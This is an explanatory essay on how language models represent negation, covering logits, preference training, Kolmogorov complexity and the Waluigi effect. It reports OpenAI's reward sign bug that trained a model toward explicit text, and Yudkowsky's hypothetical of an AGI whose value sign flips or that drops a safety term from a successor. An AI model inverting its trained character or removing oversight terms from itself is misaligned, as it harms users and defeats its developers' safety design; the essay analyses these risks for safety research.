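# How language models represent and handle the negation of learned concepts

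## What does it mean to negate a concept?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in doing so also learns concepts, such as what a capital city is, what flattery looks like, and how a kind person answers someone in trouble. It is not obvious how much learning a concept teaches a model about the concept's negation. This matters to AI companies because they train their models to be kind and honest, and want to know whether the same training also makes it easier for the models to be cruel or to lie. The answer depends on how the models work and on what "negation" means, since people use the word for several quite different things.

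### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might give 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A chatbot produces all its text by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" coming next rises to 77%.

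A language model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers, 126 of them in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Each layer then computes an adjustment to that vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine what adjustments the layers make. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. The word "not" in a prompt can therefore act only through activations, whereas training a model to avoid something changes the weights.

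After the last layer the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A formula, the softmax, turns the logits u into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each other token by about 2.7. The output has no separate slot for "not this token", so a model can only lower the token's logit. The probability that the token loses goes to all the others in proportion to what they already had, with no special boost for the word's opposite. If the probability of "all" fell to zero in the example above, "the" would rise from 33% to about 59% and "your" from 15% to about 27%.

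### How training shapes a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights to make each actual next token more probable. They try to lower the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is higher when that probability was low. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. When OpenAI's researchers asked an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, writing that the dog crossed the road. A base model also has no settled character, and will continue a saint's letter or a bully's, depending on which it is given.

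Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. To make an assistant, developers usually start with instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with good responses. According to Barolo, the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, included roughly 13,000 human-written examples. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model still learns by imitating text.

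In training on human preferences, people, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt. The language model is then trained to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the model also learns from this feedback what not to say. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* contrasts this training, which applies to whole responses, with instruction tuning, which often teaches particular sequences of tokens. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score meant to predict what people would prefer. They then adjust the language model towards high scores, while limiting how far it may drift from where it started. Many developers add a further stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program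 can check, such as mathematics.

Preference training thus uses explicit positive and negative signs, which an engineer can reverse by mistake.

### Four senses of negation

Suppose a company has trained an assistant to be kind, and a user tells it they have failed an exam. The assistant offers comfort and a plan for the resit.

The complement of a property is everything that lacks it. Answers to a question about Spain's capital that count as "not Madrid" include Paris, Lisbon and the word "umbrella". Replies that are not kind include a bare list of exam resit dates, a soup recipe, a string of random letters and a vicious insult. An assistant told only to avoid kindness could send any of these and still follow the instruction.

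The opposite is much narrower. It lies at the far end of the concept's scale, so the opposite of "kind" is "cruel". A cruel assistant would tell the user that everyone had seen this coming. Doing that well probably takes about as much understanding of the user as comforting them does, which is one reason to suspect that a model good at kindness already has most of what it would need to be cruel.

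Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished a concept's complement from its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) calls a statement and its complement contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Opposites are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as "kind" and "cruel" are both false of a list of resit dates. We can therefore infer "not kind" from "cruel", but not "cruel" from "not kind".

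Everyday English does not clearly separate a concept's complement from its opposite. Someone who says that a friend is "not happy" usually conveys that the friend is rather unhappy, although "not sad" does not convey "happy" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the inference from "not happy" to "unhappy" to the listener's unspoken assumption that the friend must be one or the other. Since language models learn from text that people wrote, their training data probably mixes the complement and the opposite, at least for words like these.

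Reversal keeps a goal or a score and changes its sign, so that training minimises what it used to maximise. The reversed version of the kind assistant would produce whatever the reward model scores lowest, which need not be cruelty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this sort of training, reports a real case. One task was to continue a text in a positive tone, and a change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the term that penalises drift from the original model. As a result, training pushed the model towards low ratings while keeping its output close to natural language. The human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Reversing the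 reward for cheerful text therefore produced the kind of text that raters scored lowest, rather than gloomy text.

Smaller reversals include flipped preferences, where the recorded label favours the response that the rater's underlying preference would have ranked lower. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes these as ubiquitous in human feedback. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of such data, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the true score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Swapping every label is the same as replacing r with −r, a full reversal. If labels flip at random at a rate ε, the observed probability becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(r(A) − r(B)). For the better response, this stays above one half as long as ε is below one half, so random flips weaken the observed preference but do not reverse it. However,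 Xu and colleagues let the flipping rate vary from one pair of responses to another. If raters flip more than half the time on one kind of prompt, a reward model could therefore learn reversed preferences there and correct ones everywhere else.

Finally, absence means that a model stops showing a trait without taking up the opposite one. This assistant gives the user the resit dates in a neutral tone. Absence describes the model's tendencies, whereas the complement applies to each reply separately, so an assistant without any special kindness may still write a warm sympathy card when a user asks for one. Aristotle had a related notion, privation, which is the lack of something that one would expect to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newborn kitten, which is no more blind than a chair is, because nobody expects it to see yet. Similarly, an assistant that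 used to be kind can lose its kindness, but a base model cannot, because it never had a steady character.

In all four cases the share of kind replies falls, so a researcher who counts only kind replies cannot tell a cruel model from an indifferent or broken one. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of cruelty and a check that the replies still make sense.

### Concepts with several opposites, or none

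A concept has an opposite only if it sits near one of the two ends of a scale, as hot and cold do. Most characters sit on many scales at once, so their opposites are harder to define.

A concept can have several opposites, depending on what is reversed. The opposite of a chatbot that preaches Christianity could be a Satanist, who still preaches but for the other side, or an atheist, who has dropped the belief. It could also be a scientist, if the scale runs from faith to experiment, or perhaps a nihilist. The opposite of a hero is a villain on the scale from good to bad, but a mentor on the scale from youthful vigour to aged wisdom. Most people would say "villain" first, perhaps because good and bad feel more basic. The opposite of a therapist might be the client, who is the other party in the relationship, or someone who secretly tries to damage your mental health.

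A character with n features that can each be reversed independently has 2ⁿ − 1 partly or wholly inverted versions: 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Few of these would seem to anyone like *the* opposite, and which ones do depends on human habits of comparison that a model could only have learned from text. The same problem arises in logic on a smaller scale. The philosopher Peter Geach observed that "every cat detests every dog" has only one contradictory, however it is worded, but at least two contraries with different meanings: "no cat detests every dog" and "there is no dog that every cat detests".

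Some concepts have no opposite. If a chatbot answers every message with "plant :3", the closest thing to an opposite is not doing so, and the same is true of "speaks English". For other concepts, the complement and the opposite are the same because only one alternative exists. For example, a whole number that is not even is odd.

Anyone who predicts that training a model towards a trait will make "the opposite" easier to reach should say beforehand which opposite they mean. Otherwise almost any bad behaviour will seem to confirm the prediction.

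### What a negation costs in bits

Probabilities let us measure the gap between a concept's complement and its opposite. If a model gives something a prior probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 corresponds to 1 bit, 1/4 to 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit.

If 1% of the characters a model might write are extremely kind, then "not extremely kind" has a probability of 99% and provides only −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits of information, because it rules out so few characters. If another 1% are extremely cruel, "extremely cruel" provides −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. Ruling out the extremely kind characters raises the probability of an extremely cruel one only from 1% to 1 in 99, so specifying "extremely cruel" still takes another 6.63 bits.

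The number of bits depends on how common the property is. For even and odd numbers, both negations take 1 bit to specify. If 99% of an assistant's replies are kind, "not kind" takes 6.64 bits and still leaves open whether the reply is cruel, neutral or nonsense. A concept with several opposites needs more bits to specify which one is meant. If "preacher" has four equally likely opposites, choosing among them takes another 2 bits.

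But 6.64 bits is the price of an extremely cruel character for a model that starts from nothing. A model that already has the concept of extreme kindness may have a shorter way there, something like "the same, with the sign changed". Whether it does breaks down into three questions:

- Is a negation cheap in theory once the concept is known? The usual argument that it is rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given thing.
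- How do models represent negation? They have to process the word "not" somehow, and they might store "kind" and "cruel" as one direction in their activations with two signs, or as two separate things.
- Does training on a concept bring its opposite nearer? The claim that it does goes by the name of the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

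## Why should a negation be cheap to specify?

The claim that a negation takes little extra information to specify comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that recognises kind replies needs only a few more symbols to recognise all the other replies instead. The proof is very short, but extending the result to cruel chatbots requires further assumptions.

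### Complexity as the length of a program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. Written out, it takes 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can also print it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print them too. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, however, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

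The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is unrelated to x, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x without any input. If x is a photograph and y is its negative, K(x|y) is tiny, no matter how detailed the picture is.

These lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A machine that runs only Lisp can run a Java program if a compiler translates it first, so the two languages' values of K(x) differ by at most the length of a compiler, whatever x is. Mathematicians write O(1) for a quantity that stays below a fixed limit for every x. The limit can be large, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that it means little to give an exact number of bits as the complexity of one particular object. No program can compute K(x) for every x. A file compressor such as gzip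 gives an upper estimate, but in general nobody can be sure that no shorter program exists.

### Swapping yes and no

Treat a concept as a program f that reads a text and answers yes or no. Its complement, not-f, answers yes exactly where f answers no. The proof that they cost almost the same takes two lines:

1. Run the shortest program for f and swap its answer. This computes not-f, so K(not-f) ≤ K(f) + c, where c is the length of the instruction to run a program and swap its answer.
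2. Run the shortest program for not-f and swap its answer. This computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(not-f) + c.

The two complexities therefore differ by at most c. A machine given either f or not-f needs only the swapping instruction to produce the other, so K(not-f|f) and K(f|not-f) are both at most about c.

In Python, the negation of a function f can be written as "lambda x: not f(x)", which takes 18 characters, or 144 bits, however complicated f is. Suppose someone labels a million replies "kind" or "unkind" by tossing a coin. The labels have no pattern, so a program that reproduces them will almost certainly need about a million bits. The opposite labels have no pattern either, but producing them from the original labels takes only 144 more bits.

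The same reasoning applies beyond yes-or-no answers. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) proves that applying any fixed computable transformation to an object raises its complexity by at most a constant. If the transformation is also one-to-one, so that a program can undo it, the complexity cannot fall by more than a constant either. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), an English translation of early work by the mathematician Leonid Levin, contains the same observation. Negation is one-to-one, so a concept and its negation have the same complexity up to a constant. An instruction to replace every answer with "yes" is as short as an instruction to swap the answers, but it destroys the concept, and recovering f would then require a description of length K(f). Because a swap can be undone, a filter that removes insults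 can be turned, with one swap, into a filter that keeps the insults and removes everything else.

The proof applies directly to the complement, one of the four senses of negation. It also works for reversal if a minus sign replaces the swap. For example, the reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* was built from a language model with 774 million weights. At 16 bits each, those weights take up about 12 billion bits, and reversing the reward adds only one character, the minus sign.

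The proof does not cover opposites, because "everything that is not kind" does not single out cruelty. To show that an opposite can be specified briefly, we need an extra assumption about how concepts are built.

### Characters as lists of traits with signs

In 2023, Cleo Nardo proposed that negating a trait takes little extra information once the trait is defined, as one of three explanations of the Waluigi effect. Nardo calls the character that a developer wants a "luigi" and its inversion a "waluigi", and sums up the argument as "traits are complex, valences are simple". On this view, a character is a list of traits, each with a valence, or sign, such as plus for polite and minus for deceitful. Defining politeness takes a lot of information, because what counts as polite depends on who is speaking, to whom and about what. The sign takes one bit, or a single number if characters can be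 more or less polite.

Making a model play a particular luigi therefore takes a lot of work, whether through fine-tuning, human feedback or a careful prompt, and nearly all of that work goes into specifying the traits. Once the traits are specified, getting the waluigi only requires changing their signs. In symbols, K(waluigi|luigi) is far smaller than K(waluigi).

Some invented numbers show how large the saving could be. Suppose a character has 20 traits, each from a menu of 4,096. Choosing one trait takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits and its sign takes 1 more, so the whole character costs 20 × 13 = 260 bits. Someone who already has the character pays much less for a variation on it:

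| What to specify | Number of possibilities | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A new character from scratch | 2²⁶⁰ | 260 |
| The same traits with all 20 signs flipped | 1 | a small constant |
| The same traits with exactly one sign flipped | 20 | 4.3 |
| The same traits with exactly three signs flipped | 1,140 | 10.2 |
| The same traits with exactly ten signs flipped | 184,756 | 17.5 |
| The same traits with any set of signs flipped | 1,048,576 | 20 |

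Even the dearest variation costs 20 bits, one for each trait, or about 8% of the price of a new character. The saving grows with the complexity of the traits: at 100 bits per trait, the signs would make up only about 1% of the total. (A thriftier code that ignored the order of the traits would save about 61 of the 260 bits, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Flipping every sign takes less information to specify than flipping a chosen few, because the chosen few have to be listed. If models worked this way, it should be easier to turn a good character into one who is bad in every respect than into one who is cruel but still honest, punctual and well informed. This prediction is fairly risky, so it is a useful test of the argument.

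The answer depends mainly on whether a trait and its opposite share a definition. If a model represents rudeness as the negation of politeness, the table's figures hold. If it learns rudeness separately, specifying a rude character takes another 12 bits, and inverting all 20 traits takes about 240 bits instead of a small constant. A shared definition seems natural for hot and cold, but much less so for a preacher, who has several opposites. Kolmogorov complexity cannot settle whether a particular model shares definitions, because that depends on how the model stores opposites.

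### From short programs to probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities rather than searching for short programs, so the argument requires a link between program length and probability. That link is exact for one idealised predictor.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces this predictor through an idea of Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field. Instead of a monkey at a typewriter, imagine a monkey at a computer, typing the bits of a program at random. The monkey types any particular program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The universal prior m(x) is the total probability that the monkey's program prints x:

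m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), with the sum running over all programs p that print x.

A monkey typing 0s and 1s at random would produce 10,000 ones in a row with probability 2^(−10,000). If a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey only has to type a loop that prints the ones, which has probability 2^(−200) if the loop takes 200 bits. Simple outputs are therefore far more probable than random ones of the same length. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this distribution, the universal prior, as "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

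The definition requires every program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. Otherwise, as Bédard shows, the monkey could add any junk to the end of a working program, each version would count separately, and the sum would be infinite.

Levin's coding theorem then states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1).

The first half of the proof is that the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. The second half, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out compactly, uses the fact that the values of m(x) add up to at most 1. This guarantees a code in which every x has a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits. A codeword together with a fixed decoder is a program for x, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than the codeword. However many long programs an object has, it can therefore be probable only if it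 also has a short one.

Surprisal is −log₂ of a probability. It was 6.64 bits for "extremely cruel" when 1% of characters were extremely cruel. We can call it prior surprisal when the probability is the one a model assigns before any further evidence. Under the universal prior, prior surprisal and Kolmogorov complexity agree up to a constant, so a negation that takes few bits to specify is also relatively probable. If the swap takes 20 bits, not-f has a probability of at least about one in a million for a machine that has f, however complicated f is. That is far higher than 2^(−260), the chance of finding the 260-bit character from scratch.

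The word "given" has two meanings here, and the difference matters a lot for negation. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, proves that the coding theorem also holds for K(x|y) when the machine receives y as an input it can compute with. The theorem fails for ordinary conditional probability, in which y is an event that has happened. Suppose y is the set of kind characters. If we learn that a character belongs to the set, every character outside it has probability zero and therefore an infinite code length. If a machine instead receives the set as an input, a fairly short program can use it to find characters outside the set.

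Training an assistant to be kind plausibly has two effects on the model. It may sharpen the model's concept of kindness, which is equally useful for describing unkindness. It also gives the model evidence that this assistant is kind, which makes an unkind reply less probable. The argument from Kolmogorov complexity applies only to the first effect.

A trained model's prior is not m in any case. The universal prior is incomputable, and Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, points out that people can use only approximations to it. A language model computes one particular distribution P, which depends on its training data and its design. For any computable P, Gács gives the inequality

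K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + c.

For a large model, K(P) could be billions of bits, which would make the inequality almost uninformative. It is more useful to treat the model as a given input, so that its length isn't counted. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that such inequalities still hold when every complexity in them has the same extra input, which gives K(x|P) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c. Anything to which the model assigns a high probability therefore has a short description given the model.

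A string can have a short description and still be improbable under a given model. For example, a program of a few hundred characters can print 10,000 digits of π starting from the billionth, but a model that has neither memorised nor computed those digits can do no better than give each one a probability of about 1 in 10. Encoding the whole string under the model's prior then takes about 33,000 bits. Similarly, there may be a short route from "kind" to "cruel" even if a given model doesn't put much probability on it.

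Nardo anticipated this problem and suggested that the relevant measure inside a language model is probably description length under that model's prior, which Nardo calls "semiotic complexity". Nardo had not worked out how it relates to Kolmogorov complexity. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with semiotic complexity makes the mathematical argument an empirical one, since researchers can try to estimate how probable a cruel character is before and after training. If training for kindness reduced the description length of "extremely cruel" from 6.64 bits to 3, that would support the argument. If it cut the probability to 1 in 10,000, the description length would rise to 13.3 bits, and the short program would matter little in practice for that model.

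### The OpenAI sign bug

The best-known case of a goal changing its sign is OpenAI's accident with the model that was supposed to write cheerful text. The formula for the reward explains why the explicit text it wrote instead was fluent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives it as

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The logarithm is large when π is much higher than ρ. Subtracting it penalises drift away from normal prose, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

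The penalty is essential because the reward model learned from comparisons between passages of fairly ordinary prose, so its scores mean little for other kinds of text. One of the paper's samples from a run without the penalty includes the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", even though that run had the correct sign and was rewarding positive text.

If we write D for log(π/ρ), the possible mistakes are easy to compare:

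- r − βD is the intended reward, and leads to cheerful, fluent text.
- −r + βD is the same reward with a minus sign in front of the whole expression. It favours low scores and also as much drift as possible, so it leads to gibberish.
- −r − βD favours low scores but still penalises drift, so it leads to fluent text of the kind that raters liked least.

OpenAI's account makes sense if the code change put a minus sign in front of the whole reward and also flipped the sign of the penalty inside it. The two flips cancelled out for the penalty, so only the score was reversed. Either flip alone would have rewarded the model for drifting.

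In the paper's ideal solution to this sort of training problem, the new model's probabilities, π, are proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), which is the original model's probabilities, ρ, reweighted by the score, r. Suppose β is 1 and two continuations, scored +2 and −2, are equally likely under the original model. The ideal new model favours the better one by about 55 to 1. With the bug, the formula becomes ρ × exp(−r/β), and the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the worse one. The bug does not change ρ, which contains everything the original model had learned about English, so this is quite close to the picture of complex traits and simple signs.

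*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer's script for a popular video about the accident, refers to "a single minus sign". Two sign flips still take little information to specify. If a program has 1,000 places where a sign could change, picking out two takes about 19 bits.

The reversed training produced explicit text rather than just gloomy text because raters had to give explicit text low ratings even when its tone was positive. Those ratings taught OpenAI's reward model to score explicit text lowest, so the reversed training could produce more of it without anyone having to collect examples for that purpose.

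The bug is good evidence that a small edit can reverse a trained score, but much weaker evidence about finished models. The faulty code still had to train the model before it produced explicit text, and Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, not its running time. The accident does not show that a model that had already learned to be cheerful was a few bits away from being obscene.

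The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after the run finished. They suggested giving raters something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

### Yudkowsky's warning about sign errors

Two years before OpenAI published its account, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) warned about this kind of mistake in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He was concerned with far more powerful systems, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Suppose an AGI contains an exact statement of everything humans value, V, and acts to make V as large as possible. A system that makes V as small as possible has almost the same design, so a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a badly built machine might turn one into the other.

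Yudkowsky thinks this would be worse than an ordinary AI disaster. An AGI with a random goal might kill everyone as a side effect, but one that minimised V would seek out whatever humans dislike most. He calls the risk of such fates worse than death "hyperexistential". An extortionist could also use V to identify the most effective threat.

Yudkowsky also considers an obvious reply in the Arbital entry that contains the warning. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that answers −34, yet nobody worries about this, and engineers simply try to prevent errors. He accepts that this may be the best we can do about ordinary catastrophes, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. But he argues that far fewer designs lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay well away from them.

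One way to do this would be to plant a decoy. The designers could add a term W to the AGI's goal that treats the appearance of a certain meaningless string on paper as the worst possible outcome. If the goal's sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with harmless paper. Yudkowsky rejects this because a capable AGI whose sign had not flipped would work out that such paper was a danger only because W was part of its goal. It would then have a reason to leave W out of any successor it built.

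Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the information out. An early AGI could carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, without a full description of human values. If people had to label outcomes for it, they could use the same label, "bad", for death and for anything worse. No change of sign could then lead the system to the worst outcomes, because nothing in it would distinguish them from other bad ones. This fits the negation bound well, because a description of the reverse of V is only a constant longer than a description of V, so the designers of a system that contains V cannot make the reverse hard to specify.

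OpenAI told its raters to treat explicit text as especially bad, which is roughly what Yudkowsky advises against. If the raters had treated it like other gloomy text, training on the reversed reward would probably have produced a mixture of explicit and gloomy passages.

It is unclear how far developers could follow the advice. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that any method of learning what people value will reveal just as much about what they disvalue, because value is mostly comparative. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, we have to compare it with not eating one. Training on human preferences has this form, since each comparison that identifies a better response also identifies a worse one. Another comment says that succeeding would have a drawback, because an AGI that could not tell death from something worse would have no reason to choose the lesser evil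 if it had to pick between them.

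## When does the cheapness argument fail?

The proof that a complement needs only a few extra symbols allows programs to take any form and run for any length of time. A language model has a fixed design and does a limited amount of computation for each token. It also has to learn its concepts from examples, and it writes text instead of answering yes or no. Any of these differences could make a negation hard for a model to handle, though some matter much more than others.

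### The form of the description

Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to name a customer and give that customer's balance in the same reply. Let xᵢ mean that the reply names customer i, and yᵢ that it gives customer i's balance. A reply breaks the rule if

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ).

This description of the forbidden replies is an OR of ANDs, with one term for each of the n customers. Describing the permitted replies in the same form takes 2ⁿ terms, because a permitted reply must leave out the name or the balance for each customer, and each term covers one combination of those choices. For 20 customers, 20 terms describe the forbidden replies and 1,048,576 describe the permitted ones.

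No shorter list works. There are 2ⁿ replies that leave out exactly one of the two items for every customer. Any two of them differ on some customer, with one omitting the name and the other the balance, so a term that covers both replies cannot mention that customer. Such a term would also cover a reply that gives both the customer's name and balance, which breaks the rule. Each of the 2ⁿ replies therefore needs its own term.

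The explosion disappears if we can change the form. "For every customer, leave out the name or leave out the balance" is an AND of ORs with only n parts. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen formats for logical descriptions. Neither ORs of ANDs nor ANDs of ORs can be negated efficiently in general without changing form, but decision diagrams can. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a 1 or a 0, so we can negate it by swapping the 1s and 0s. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) proves that one fairly recent format can't be negated efficiently in general, and notes that the same question about a more general version had been open for over twenty years.

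Simple machines that read text show the same pattern. A finite automaton reads one letter at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at each step, and it accepts a word if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. To accept words with a repeated letter, it can guess which letter will recur, wait for that letter, and then wait for it again. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (Karandikar, Niewerth and Schnoebelen, 2014) shows that this takes only k + 2 states for an alphabet of k letters, or 28 for English. Accepting words in which no letter repeats takes 2ᵏ states, or about 67 million for English, because no guess can establish that nothing repeats and the automaton has to keep track of the set of letters it has read.

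According to *Nondeterministic State Complexity for Suffix-Free Regular Languages* (2010), the complement of a nondeterministic automaton with m states never needs more than 2ᵐ states, but sometimes needs that many, even with a two-letter alphabet. *A superpolynomial lower bound for the size of non-deterministic complement* (2017) proves that the number of states needed can still grow faster than any polynomial in m when the automaton has at most one successful sequence of moves for each word.

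A deterministic automaton has only one possible move at each step. Negating it takes no extra states, because we can swap its accepting and rejecting states. But a deterministic automaton already needs about 67 million states to recognise repeated letters. Guessing greatly reduces the number of states needed to recognise that a letter repeats, but not the number needed to recognise that none does.

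A language model is more like the deterministic automaton in this respect. It runs each text through the same layers and computes one set of numbers, whatever the answer is. If one of those numbers is a score for kindness, the next layer can multiply it by −1. So the objection about the format of the description is weak when the model has already computed a score for the concept.

### Running time

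Negation can also be easy to describe but slow to carry out. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in the class coNP if every no answer has one.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found on March 18, 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm its length of 855,597 units by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

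Yet "there is a shorter trip" and "there is no shorter trip" have equally short programs. Both try every possible trip, and only the final answer differs. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so the bound on how much length a swap adds to the program still holds. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks short proofs for its no answers. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem in NP has a fast solution.

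Some methods can establish a no as easily as a yes. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a given list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is still very slow. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published an algorithm that counts the solutions faster than the hypothesis allowed. Counting gives the answer in both cases, because a count of zero means that no solution exists.

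Flipping only some of the signs in a calculation can make it much harder than flipping all of them. The determinant of a 2×2 grid of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine many products, over six billion for a 13×13 grid. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Mathematicians know fast ways to compute the determinant. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026 that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

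Negating the whole determinant takes one extra step. Making the signs of all its terms positive is almost as easy to describe, but it removes the cancellations that the shortcuts for computing a determinant rely on. If we picture a character as a list of traits with signs, any set of sign changes takes at most one bit per trait to describe. A short list of changes could still describe a character that is hard for a model to work out, although nobody has shown that characters behave like determinants.

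### Programs that never answer

Swapping answers also works only if the program always gives an answer. Some programs answer yes to certain inputs and run forever on the rest. Swapping their answers turns each yes into a no, but the programs still run forever on the other inputs.

Arif (2026), in *A Factor-Two Lower Bound for Complementing Two-Way Deterministic Finite Automata*, studies how many more states an automaton can need to recognize the negation of a concept than the concept itself. These automata can move back and forth over a text, and a run that never ends counts as a no. For every n ≥ 22, Arif constructs a concept that needs n states and whose complement needs 2n.

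Doubling is a modest increase, but for ordinary programs no increase is large enough. A computer can list all the programs that eventually halt by running them in turns, a step at a time, and printing each one when it stops, but no computer can list all the programs that never halt. If one could, we could find out whether any given program halts by running both lists until the program appeared on one of them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

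The bound on what a swap requires still holds, because it applies only to concepts for which some program answers yes or no to every text. This includes any finite table, even one that no general method could have produced, such as a record of which of the first million programs halt.

This problem never arises when a language model scores a text, because the computation always finishes. But writing text is closer to listing. A procedure that lists kind replies forever doesn't give us a way to identify the unkind ones. If training teaches a model only to produce kind replies, the model may not compute a yes-or-no answer that could be reversed.

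### Learning from what people wrote

In pretraining, a model mostly sees text that people chose to write, without a matching list of sentences they would never write. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied this kind of learning in 1967. His abstract (reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) distinguishes a "text", which presents only sentences that belong to a language, from an "informant", which presents all possible sentences and labels each one as belonging or not. A learner can identify any context-sensitive language, a broad class of formal languages, from an informant, but it cannot identify every language from a text, even within the much simpler class that finite automata recognise.

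*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof, which laughter illustrates well. Let L₁ contain only "ha", L₂ contain "ha" and "haha", and so on, and let L∞ contain laughs of every length. The learner hears sentences from one of these languages and guesses which language it is after each sentence. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that.

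1. A hostile teacher repeats "ha" until the learner settles on L₁, then adds "haha" until it settles on L₂, and continues in this way.
2. If the learner at some point settles on L∞, the teacher stops adding longer laughs. All the sentences then come from some finite Lₙ, and the learner is wrong.
3. If the learner never settles on L∞, the teacher either gets stuck at a language that the learner fails to recognise, or keeps adding longer laughs forever. In that case the language is L∞ and the learner never identifies it.

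An informant would solve the problem. As soon as the learner hears that "hahahaha" is not in the language, it can rule out L∞.

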